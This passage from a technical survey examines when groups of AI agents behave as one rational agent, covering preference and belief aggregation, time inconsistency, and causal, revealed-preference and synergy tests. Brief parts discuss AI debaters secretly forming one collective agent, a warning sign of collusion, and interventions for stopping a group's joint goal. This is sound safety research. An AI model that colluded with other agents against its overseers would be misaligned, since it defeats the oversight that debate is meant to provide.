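Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement gives an outside observer no reason to act if the members agree only because their reasons differ. On this view, the group should ignore the gentlemen's agreement to duel, so the duel is not a counterexample to the idea of a rational group.

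Gilboa and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. This condition is enough to make the group's utility a weighted combination of the members' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that even when members agree on a probability, they may do so for contradictory reasons. For example, some people might believe that Brexit will harm the British economy because they think government advisers predict this and are right, while others might believe it because they think the advisers deny it and are wrong.

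Whether these replies succeed depends on who decides how the group works. An operator who designs an AI team can ignore agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. If the members must consent to the arrangement, they have less reason to accept this, because given its own beliefs, each expects to do worse.

### Efficient plans that settle bets

Parties with different beliefs might build an AI system together and choose its plan in advance. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They don't care about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of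 $0.9\times30=27$. Always splitting the cake would give each 20.

No fixed weights produce this plan. With weight $r$ on Alice's utility and $1-r$ on Bob's, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$. Whatever the color, the robot would give Bob everything if $r$ were below one third, split the cake if $r$ were between one third and two thirds, and give Alice everything if $r$ were above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the color to break the tie, but one of them would still expect at most 20.

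Critch and Russell proved that a plan is efficient if and only if, for some starting weights, it maximizes at each step a sum of the owners' expected utilities with weights

$$w_i(t)\;\propto\; w_i(0)\times P_i(\text{observations up to } t),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that owner $i$'s original beliefs assigned to those observations, given what the robot had done. If the starting weights are equal, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. This is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula returns.

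Desai, Critch and Russell prove the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) by imagining a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the robot is in a world where Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility matters. If it lands tails, the same is true for Bob. The probabilities of heads and tails are the starting weights. A robot that maximizes expected utility without seeing the coin maximizes exactly the weighted sum above, and it updates its belief about which world it is in as it observes more.

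Suppose more cakes arrive, and each owner keeps the same 90% confidence about every one. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, so after three in a row the ratio is 729 to 1. The robot will then side with Alice in nearly every later conflict, including those unrelated to cake. Bob accepted this risk because he gave three red cakes only a one in a thousand chance. Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the owners remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. They also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

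The robot is a coherent maximizer only if its utility function may depend on the cake's color. Such a function describes the robot's behavior because it can make cake for Alice worth more when the cake is red. No fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities can describe that behavior. An observer who ignores the color, as both owners would if they lived alone, sees a robot that favors Alice one day and Bob the next. The weights on the owners' utilities change with evidence, whereas the Negishi weights in the previous section changed with prices and endowments.

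### A betting market that updates like one reasoner

Some betting markets shift weight in the same way without any joint plan. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes its wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to staking a share $p$ of its wealth on the event and the rest against it, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the event. The two stakes partly cancel, and they cancel fully, leaving no net bet, when $p$ matches the market price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets in which everyone bets this way and ignores their own effect on prices.

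Suppose two bettors each have half of the wealth, and give the event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4.

| | Staked on the event | Staked against it | Wealth if it occurs | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor with belief 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Bettor with belief 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

A contract that pays 1 credit if the event occurs costs 0.6, the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event occurs, the stakes on it share the whole pot. Each bettor's wealth $w_i$ becomes

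$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},$$

which is Bayes' rule. A single reasoner who gave each bettor an even chance of being right would now put two thirds on the first. If the bettors keep their beliefs for the next event of the same kind, its price is $\tfrac23\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.4=\tfrac23$, exactly that reasoner's forecast.

Critch and Russell's theorem prescribes the same division of wealth for parties with logarithmic utility, if their starting weights equal their starting wealth. Here, though, nobody has to agree on a plan or know what the others believe.

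In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs bet repeatedly on an event whose true probability was one half. The price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had occurred, even though no bettor changed its beliefs. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was distributed among the bettors almost exactly as a Bayesian who initially considered every probability equally likely would distribute belief among the possible probabilities.

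The market also does well on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Log loss penalizes a forecaster by $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. Under log loss, the market's total loss exceeds that of any bettor $i$ by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. This holds because a bettor that gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the market does gains wealth in proportion, and its share cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 equally rich bettors, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most about 6.9, however many rounds they play.

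The result depends on how the members bet. When all the bettors in another simulation staked only a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends, wealth stayed more spread out and the price remained volatile, although the true probability never changed. The price followed a running average that gave recent rounds more weight.

Even a perfect Kelly market behaves like a single reasoner only in its forecasts. If its members also spend their wealth on computing and expert review, and differ in how much of each they want, every settled bet moves wealth between members and so changes the mix the market buys.

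### Two formulas for pooling beliefs

A group can also pool its members' probabilities with a formula, without betting. The linear pool and the logarithmic pool are

$$P_{\text{lin}}(s)=\sum_i\beta_i\,p_i(s),\qquad P_{\log}(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool is the ordinary average. The logarithmic pool is a geometric average, so a state scores low if any member with substantial weight considers it very unlikely.

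Dietrich compares them using another version of the duel. Either the first gentleman is stronger, or the second is stronger, or they are equally strong but the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon.

| Group's probability that the first man wins | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
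|---|---|---|
| Pool beliefs first, then update on the news | 83% | 80% |
| Update each man's beliefs first, then pool | 72% | 80% |

With the utilities in this example, the linear group prefers a duel at 83% but not at 72%, so its decision depends on whether it pools beliefs before or after updating on the news, which should not matter. The logarithmic pool avoids this problem because news multiplies every member's probability for a state by the same factor. Since the exponents add up to 1, the pooled probability is multiplied by that factor too.

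A Kelly market uses a linear pool and still updates correctly because its weights change. The first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. If their weights shift from equal to three quarters and one quarter, pooling their updated beliefs gives 83%, the same result as updating the pooled belief. Dietrich notes that weights based only on the members' current beliefs would not be enough. The market succeeds because wealth reflects past forecasts, which can't be recovered from current beliefs.

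Dietrich also proved that if a group maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and responds continuously to its members' preferences, it must combine utilities linearly and beliefs logarithmically. The proof assumes at least three possible states and a very weak form of unanimity that applies only when members share all their beliefs. So a group whose members disagree about the facts can be a fully rational agent, but it must sometimes overrule all of them. In Dietrich's example, before the news arrives, both men want the duel but the group doesn't.

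One drawback of the logarithmic pool is that its result, unlike the linear pool's, depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose two AI agents both think that a training run has a 50% chance of success. The first gives a 49% chance to a failure caused by the data and 1% to one caused by the hardware, and the second gives the reverse. If the group pools only "success" and "failure", it gets a 50% chance of success. If it lists the two kinds of failure separately, each gets a geometric average of only 7%, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% raises the chance of success to 78%.

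### When every member gains by pooling

A pooled distribution can also stand for what a composite agent will do. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each part of a neural network as an agent whose probabilities express both what it predicts and what it favors. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns. The agent gains by joining a group if the pooled distribution $P$ gives it a higher expected utility than its own distribution $P_i$:

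$$\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o)\;>\;\sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o).$$

They proved that no linear pool can make every member gain. To see why, average the members' gains using the pool's own weights. The result is

$$-\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\,\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_i),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The average gain therefore can't be positive. Lee and colleagues explain this by noting that sampling from a linear pool is the same as picking a member at random and letting it decide, which can be costly for those who disagree with it.

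A logarithmic pool also can't benefit both of two agents that disagree about the probabilities of two outcomes. The pooled probability of outcome A lies between the agents' own probabilities. It is lower than the first agent's, say, so that agent gains only if it favors the other outcome, meaning it gave A a probability below one half. The pooled probability is then higher than the second agent's, so the second agent gains only if it gave A more than one half. These conditions can't both hold, because the first agent gave A the higher probability.

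With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain from pooling. Suppose two agents give the outcomes probabilities of (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.01, 0.19). An equally weighted logarithmic pool gives about (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Both agents favor the first outcome, and each gives the other's second choice a probability of only 0.01, so the logarithmic pool makes the first outcome more likely. A linear pool gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and lowers both utilities to −0.81. Lee and colleagues also constructed a group whose members can't all gain under any positive weights.

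An agent judging by its own beliefs would always expect its own forecasts to earn the best logarithmic score, so these gains are not improvements in forecasting. The theorems matter for networks that produce an outcome by predicting it, as a language model does when it picks its next word. They apply directly to models that add up the scores that several components give each outcome and then convert the totals to probabilities, because this is logarithmic pooling.

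### Patience

Members can agree on every fact and still differ in how much they value the future. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 values a reward one period away at 90% of the same reward now, and a reward $t$ periods away at $0.9^t$ times the same reward now. Suppose another member has a discount factor of 0.5 and the group maximizes the equally weighted average of their utilities from shared rewards.

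| The group's options | Value of 10 | Value of 13 one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 13 next period | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 10 or 13 in period 11 | 1.75 | 2.04 |

The group prefers 10 now to 13 next period, but it plans to wait for the 13 when the same choice is ten periods away. If it still uses equal weights when period 10 arrives, it will change its mind and take the 10. Neither member would change its mind, because the patient one prefers to wait and the impatient one prefers the 10 however far away the choice is. An outsider could charge the group a small fee today to swap the earlier reward for the later one, then another in period 10 to swap back.

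The group's preferences reverse because the impatient member hardly cares about distant rewards. For a choice between now and the next period, the group's discount factor is 0.7, the average of its two members' factors. For a choice between periods 10 and 11, it is almost 0.9, the patient member's factor.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that whenever members' discount factors differ, every efficient way of combining their utilities, not just a weighted sum, is time-inconsistent unless it follows one member's preferences alone. Voting doesn't help, because it can make the group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

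With many members, the group can look like a familiar kind of impatient person. In an earlier version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv show that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group discounts hyperbolically. A reward $t$ periods away is worth

$$\int_0^1\delta^t\,d\delta=\frac{1}{1+t}$$

of its immediate value. Psychologists and economists often use curves of this shape to describe individuals who plan to be patient later but want their rewards now.

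People who choose on behalf of others show the same pattern. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked subjects to act as "social planners" for people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners favored the present in this inconsistent way, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they added up utilities, while the others also cared to varying degrees about how the payoffs were distributed.

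### Which assumption to give up

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two separate requirements, stationarity and time invariance. A group is stationary if delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change how it ranks them today. It is time invariant if it applies the same ranking at every date, with each option's timing measured from that date. Millner and Heal call a group time consistent only if it has no reason to abandon its plan later. Any two of these three properties imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must also give up time invariance or time consistency.

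If it gives up time invariance, it can keep to its plans. Millner and Heal show that a group that maximizes a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when the weights change as

$$w_i(t)\;\propto\; w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\,t},$$

where $\delta_i$ is member $i$'s discount factor. In the example, the patient member's weight rises from 50% at the start to 64% after one period, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. When period 10 arrives, the group values waiting at 11.7 and the immediate reward at 10, so it waits as planned. The weights follow the same rule as in the cake example, with $\delta_i^t$ in place of the probability of the observations. The patient member gradually takes over, but the impatient one has already had more influence over the early rewards, which it cared about most.

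Keeping time invariance instead can be unfair to patient members. In Millner and Heal's example, twin sisters inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much more of her share than patient Bertha. A time-consistent planner would leave Bertha's savings alone. A time-invariant planner would apply the original equal weights to the remaining money, taking some from Bertha and giving it to Ada. Millner and Heal consider time invariance more plausible when the members change, as between generations. An AI team that starts each task with new copies and equal weights might resemble this case, and could undo an earlier team's plans.

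The other solutions also have drawbacks. A group can use one member's discount factor for every decision, or it can commit to a plan that later members can't reverse. If the resources are divisible, it can give each member a separate budget, as the planner did for the twins, but this doesn't work for a reward that everyone must share.

Developers of AI agents may be able to avoid the conflict by giving all members the same discount factor, which allows fixed weights, time invariance and time consistency together. This could be hard, since patience may depend on how long an agent expects to exist. Jackson and Yariv mention an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old Canadian man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which could make spouses value savings differently. Copies of one model could also differ in patience if each cared only about rewards during its own run and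 some runs ended sooner than others.

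## How to test whether a group is one agent

If an operator does not know what the members of an AI team believe, how patient they are or what they have agreed to, the theorems in the previous sections cannot settle whether the team acts as one agent. The operator has to test the team's behavior instead. Researchers have developed three kinds of test, which need different data and fail in different ways.

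| Kind of test | Data it needs | What it returns | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The group's behavior with and without changes to its members or surroundings | How well a single maximizer predicts the effects of those changes | The researcher assumes the wrong utility function or tries too few changes |
| Revealed preference | The group's purchases at several sets of prices and budgets | Whether one utility function, or an efficient agreement between several members, explains the purchases | The budgets give the group little chance to be inconsistent |
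| Informational | A record of what each member did over time | How much the members' actions predict jointly but not separately | The researcher mistakes interdependence for a shared goal |

### Predicting the effects of a change

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group an agent if a model with a single maximizer predicts the group's behavior, both normally and after someone intervenes. Kirman's representative investor would fail this test, because it matched the market only until the margin requirements changed.

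The test starts from a causal model with two layers. One layer contains events, such as an action, the state it leads to and the reward that follows. The other contains the rules behind those events, such as an agent's policy or the probability of a reward in each state. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules.

A part of the system is an agent if its policy is always a best response, meaning that it maximizes the expected value of one particular utility function whatever the other rules are. Since any policy maximizes a constant function, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs under at least two sets of rules. A thermostat that turns on the heater in a cold room would not qualify, because it would do the same if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The condition does not exclude parts that adapt pointlessly.

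The last step is to build a simpler model in which one decision stands for the decisions of several members. The researcher specifies how to translate outcomes ($\tau$) and interventions ($\omega$) from the detailed model to the simple one. The simple model is valid if

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\bigl(\tau(\text{outcomes})\mid y\bigr)=P_{\text{simple}}\bigl(\text{outcomes}\mid \omega(y)\bigr)$$

for every intervention $y$ that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. The members form a collective agent if the decision that stands for them is an agent in a valid simple model.

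### An actor and a critic

The definition solves a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning (training an AI system with rewards). The actor chooses actions to maximize the reward that the critic predicts, while the critic learns to predict the actual reward accurately. Neither part maximizes actual reward. A prediction that is too high would satisfy the actor's objective, and a low reward that was predicted correctly would satisfy the critic's.

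Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$ and otherwise to state 0, and the probability of a reward is $r_1$ in state 1 and $r_0$ in state 0. The critic's best prediction for action $a$ is

$$Q(a)=s_a\,r_1+(1-s_a)\,r_0,$$

which is the action's true expected reward. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, so the pair always picks the action with the higher expected reward.

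For example, let $s_0=0.2$, $s_1=0.9$, $r_0=0.3$ and $r_1=0.8$. The critic predicts 0.40 for action 0 and 0.75 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.70 and 0.35, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximizes reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all values of the four probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent. This explains why such a system has an incentive to influence the state, even though neither part has one under a standard analysis of incentives.

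The result depends on which interventions the simple model covers. If someone freezes the critic before the swap, it keeps predicting 0.40 and 0.75, and the actor keeps choosing action 1, which now earns 0.35 instead of 0.70. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the simple model has no critic, so an intervention on the critic can't be translated into it. But anyone who wants to stop a group from pursuing its joint goal might look for this kind of intervention.

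### Groups that cannot be agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's rule stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system. This requires that the simple model allow only interventions that someone could carry out in the detailed one, and that it not merge situations that the group's decision depends on. Suppose two AI agents always work quickly on easy tasks and slowly on hard ones. If the simple model records only that a task arrived, the pair will seem to change its policy when hard tasks become more common, even though neither agent's rule has changed.

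It is less clear how the result applies to language models. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, but it may act differently after reading a message that says its reward has changed. If the researcher counts this message as one of the model's observations, the model follows a fixed rule and the proof applies. Otherwise, the same model seems to adapt.

Even two agents that adapt and share a utility function may fail the test. Suppose each chooses between an old and a new file format. Both get 1 if they both choose the old format, 2 if they both choose the new one and 0 if their choices differ. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format. In a similar example, Jørgensen and colleagues show that the single-agent description becomes valid if each member assumes the other will adapt to its choice.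 Two copies of a model with the same goal might therefore be one agent or two, depending on how they reason about each other.

### Treating countries as agents

To try the method on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on how much pollution to produce. If country $c$ produces $q_c$ and the world total is $Q$, a citizen's utility is

$$a\,q_c-b\,q_c^2-d\,Q^2,$$

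where $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower $a$ for individual citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. The researchers then predicted the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent with a utility function of the same form. They compared three voting rules:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.** Citizens report their utility functions, and their country picks the level with the highest total utility. A system of payments gives everyone a reason to report honestly.
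- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator.** One randomly selected citizen decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Average error with countries as agents | Average error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

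The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. For random dictators, whose decisions vary, it uses the average level.

The first rule was certain to succeed because when citizens' utilities have this form, so does their sum, which makes each country exactly the agent that the model assumes. The remaining error comes from the neural network that learned to translate interventions on citizens into changes in the countries' utilities. The random dictator rule fails partly because nobody can predict whose utility a country will maximize, although each country does maximize one citizen's utility perfectly.

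The result for median voting is more interesting, but it is weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the simple model, country $c$ produces

$$q_c=\tfrac12\alpha_c-\delta_c\,Q,$$

where $\delta_c$ measures how much it cuts back when world pollution rises. The researchers first estimated $\delta_c$, then trained the network to choose every $\alpha_c$ from the interventions on all 1,000 citizens. Whatever levels a voting rule produces, setting $\alpha_c=2(q_c+\delta_cQ)$ reproduces them exactly. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any rule whose outcome depends only on the interventions, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter test would let $\alpha_c$ depend only on country $c$'s own citizens. A bad fit would be ambiguous too, because the researchers assumed the form of the countries' utility and a country might maximize something else.

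Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and leave groups of language models for future work. They suggest applying the test to debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate relies on the debaters being real opponents, so a finding that they form one collective agent would be a warning of collusion.

### One decision-maker or an efficient couple

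An operator can run a revealed-preference test without a causal model by varying a team's prices and budgets, recording its total purchases, and checking them against the weak axiom and the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If the purchases fail, the team is not a single maximizer, but its members may still be making efficient decisions with Pareto weights that change from one situation to the next.

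Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, developed a way to tell these cases apart for couples. It uses the substitution effects $s_{jk}$, the changes in purchases of good $j$ that a slightly higher price of good $k$ causes apart from the loss of purchasing power. For a single maximizer, these effects are symmetric, so $s_{jk}=s_{kj}$. For an efficient couple, they have the form

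$$s_{jk}=\sigma_{jk}+u_j\,v_k.$$

The symmetric part, $\sigma_{jk}$, is what the effect would be if the Pareto weights stayed fixed. $v_k$ is how much a change in the price of good $k$ shifts weight from one partner to the other, and $u_j$ is how much that shift changes purchases of good $j$. Two people have only one relative weight between them, so one list of $u$'s and one list of $v$'s must account for all the asymmetry.

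With four or fewer goods, any pattern of asymmetry fits this form, so the symmetry test needs at least five goods for a group of two. A group of $k$ members has $k-1$ relative weights that can shift, so by the same counting argument the test needs at least $2k+1$ goods. A team of ten agents needs 21, and a deployment of 1,000 copies needs 2,001. With fewer goods, we cannot tell from the asymmetry whether the group is efficient.

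Using Canadian spending surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They did not reject any of the conditions for efficient couples. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss report in *The Economics of the Family* (2010) that a study of Turkish households had similar results, except that traditional rural families behaved as if they had one decision-maker. The method can also help count decision-makers. For British couples with a child aged 16 or over, researchers rejected models with one and two decision-makers but not a model with three.

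A researcher might also reject symmetry because they chose the wrong formula for demand or grouped goods badly. These explanations become less likely if the same formula and groups work for people living alone. The operator of an AI team could test each agent alone before testing the team, but agents may not have the same preferences in both settings. Browning and colleagues note that some studies of households assume that marriage doesn't change people's preferences. *It's complicated* (2026) presents a test of whether singles and couples have the same preferences.

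### Shifting the balance of power directly

Another test works even if prices never change. It uses distribution factors, which affect the balance of power in a group but not its total budget or its members' preferences. One example is which parent receives a child benefit, which a British reform changed in the 1970s. If a group maximized one fixed utility function, these factors would not affect what it buys. In an efficient couple they can, but only through the balance of power, so the ratio of any two factors' effects must be the same for every good.

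Suppose two AI agents share a budget for computing, review and storage, which each cost 1 credit per unit. When the operator puts more of the budget in the first agent's name, the pair buys 4 more units of computing and 2 fewer each of review and storage. When the operator lets the first agent draft the plan, the pair buys 6 more units of computing. If the pair is efficient and these changes are small, it must also buy 3 fewer units each of review and storage. If it instead buys 1 fewer unit of review and 5 fewer of storage, no efficient agreement between two agents with fixed preferences can explain both changes.

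Data on human households often allow explanations other than income giving a partner more power. For example, Browning and colleagues note that if people who like clothes also tend to like working, the partner who earns more will have more clothes even if income doesn't affect power. They are more convinced by reforms that change who receives money. When South Africa extended its old-age pension, payments to grandmothers greatly improved the health of girls in the family, while equal payments to grandfathers had no significant effect. Browning and colleagues consider the evidence against a single decision-maker overwhelming, though they suspect journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

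An operator of AI agents can avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing which agent controls the budget. But being in charge may change a language model's preferences, as a role or persona would, in which case control of the budget is not a pure distribution factor.

### Tests on language models

Recent revealed-preference studies of AI have mostly tested single models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) covers four models. To check that its tasks were hard enough, the study simulated 100 agents that divided their budgets at random across 25 decisions. A test of a team would need a similar check.

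*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* goes beyond budget consistency with six separate checks. They include whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity), and whether adding an irrelevant option changes a choice. For open-weight models, the method can use the internal scores a model gives its possible answers as well as its final choices. For teams, these scores might show whether the members disagreed before settling on an answer.

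Andrews notes that researchers can collect far more choices from language models than from people, which makes tests with many goods and budgets practical. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that the results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, so an operator who updates a team's models would have to test the team again.

A test can also mislead if it pools different members' choices as if one agent had made them all. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with three people, who rank three options as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two thirds choose x over y, two thirds choose y over z, and two thirds choose z over x. An analyst who attributed these choices to a single, somewhat random agent would conclude that the agent was inconsistent, although each person is consistent.

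A different test can check whether the members are consistent. A member with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x". So if every member has a fixed ranking, the shares of members who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2, so it passes. If all three shares were 90%, they would add up to 2.7, and some members would have to be inconsistent.

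### Measuring synergy

Informational tests measure synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. These tests don't need prices or a candidate utility function. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and a light turns on if the results differ. Knowing one result doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty.

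Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate and did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of 10, so to hit most targets, some agents must guess differently from others.

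One of Riedl's measures is

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is how far the group's total is from the target in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions do when added up. A second measure captures how much two agents' guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses beyond what each reveals alone. A third captures how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error.

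Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a profession and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to adapt to them.

The prompts changed how the groups coordinated, but success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. With the third prompt, agents most often developed stable differences, such as a tendency to guess high. It was also the only prompt with which groups of three agents predicted the next group error better than chance. Riedl concludes from this that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

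The evidence for synergy itself is less clear. When Riedl pooled the groups, $S$ was significantly positive for all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than expected by chance. The pairwise measure was significant for 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the third prompt.

The results also depend on technical choices. When Riedl sorted guesses into three size classes instead of two, pairwise synergy for the third prompt disappeared after a correction for trends over time. But the third prompt was the only one with significant synergy in a comparison with simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint.

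Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, the information that agents have in common. Neither predicted success alone. Thinking about others could also backfire. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck deliberating about why the feedback seemed inconsistent, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### Why coordination doesn't show a common goal

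Riedl's agents had a common goal, but this was clear from their prompts, not from the synergy measures. Opponents can produce just as much synergy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both play at random, neither player's choice alone helps to predict the winner, but the two choices together determine the winner. All the information about the winner is therefore synergistic, although the players want opposite outcomes.

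Agents with the same goal can have no synergy. Suppose ten copies of a model always make identical choices that are best for their shared goal. Each copy gives as much information about the group's next result as the whole group does. If this amount is $I$, subtracting the ten copies' individual amounts from the group's amount gives a synergy score of $S=I-10I=-9I$. The score is negative even though the copies may together be a perfect coherent maximizer.

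Agents can also coordinate on an outcome that none of them set out to reach, as when the players in a naming game settle on one of many equally good words for an object. To test whether a group is pursuing a particular outcome, a researcher would have to make that outcome harder to reach. In Riedl's game, the researcher could secretly fix one agent's guess at zero and see whether the others still bring the total to the target. If they did so despite many different disturbances, they would be behaving as the single-agent description predicts, which a high synergy score does not imply.

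## Ensembles, copies and orchestrated teams

In many AI collections, a program averages the members' answers or counts their votes, or an orchestrator hands out tasks and assembles the results. The members never trade with, bargain with or persuade one another. Pooling can make a group's behavior steadier than its members', but steady behavior can still be inconsistent, and some groups become more reliably inconsistent as they grow.

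### What averaging removes

Suppose $n$ samples from a model each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\bigl(n\,s^2+n(n-1)\,r\,s^2\bigr)=s^2\Bigl(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\Bigr).$$

With $s^2=1$, $r=0.3$ and $n=10$, this variance is 0.37, whereas ten independent estimates would give 0.1. A hundred correlated samples give 0.307, and adding more never brings it below 0.3. Ten of these samples therefore reduce variance as much as 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number reduce it as much as $1/r$, or about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same formula for the share of correct votes in a group. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the samples share, so the expected squared error is the square of that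 bias plus the variance above.

Samples from one model have correlated errors even when they never interact. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain that for any single question, separate samples are independent draws. But the model tends to be too high on some questions and too low on others, so across many questions its samples' errors rise and fall together. These biases produce $r s^2$, the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

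In a test of this effect, ten small open-weight models made rough numerical estimates, such as the size of a population. Their errors varied by about 1.96 orders of magnitude from question to question, but by only 0.75 between samples on the same question. Bias on individual questions therefore made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging even an unlimited number of samples could remove only the other 13%.

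Mixing models helps more, because their biases differ. A pool of five models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) likewise found that mixing model families was the only change they tried that raised the limit on the number of independent agents a team is equivalent to.

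### The "Hot Mess" study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to ask how AI systems fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same errors each time, while a "hot mess" should make different ones. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts, bias squared and variance. Their main measure is

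$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

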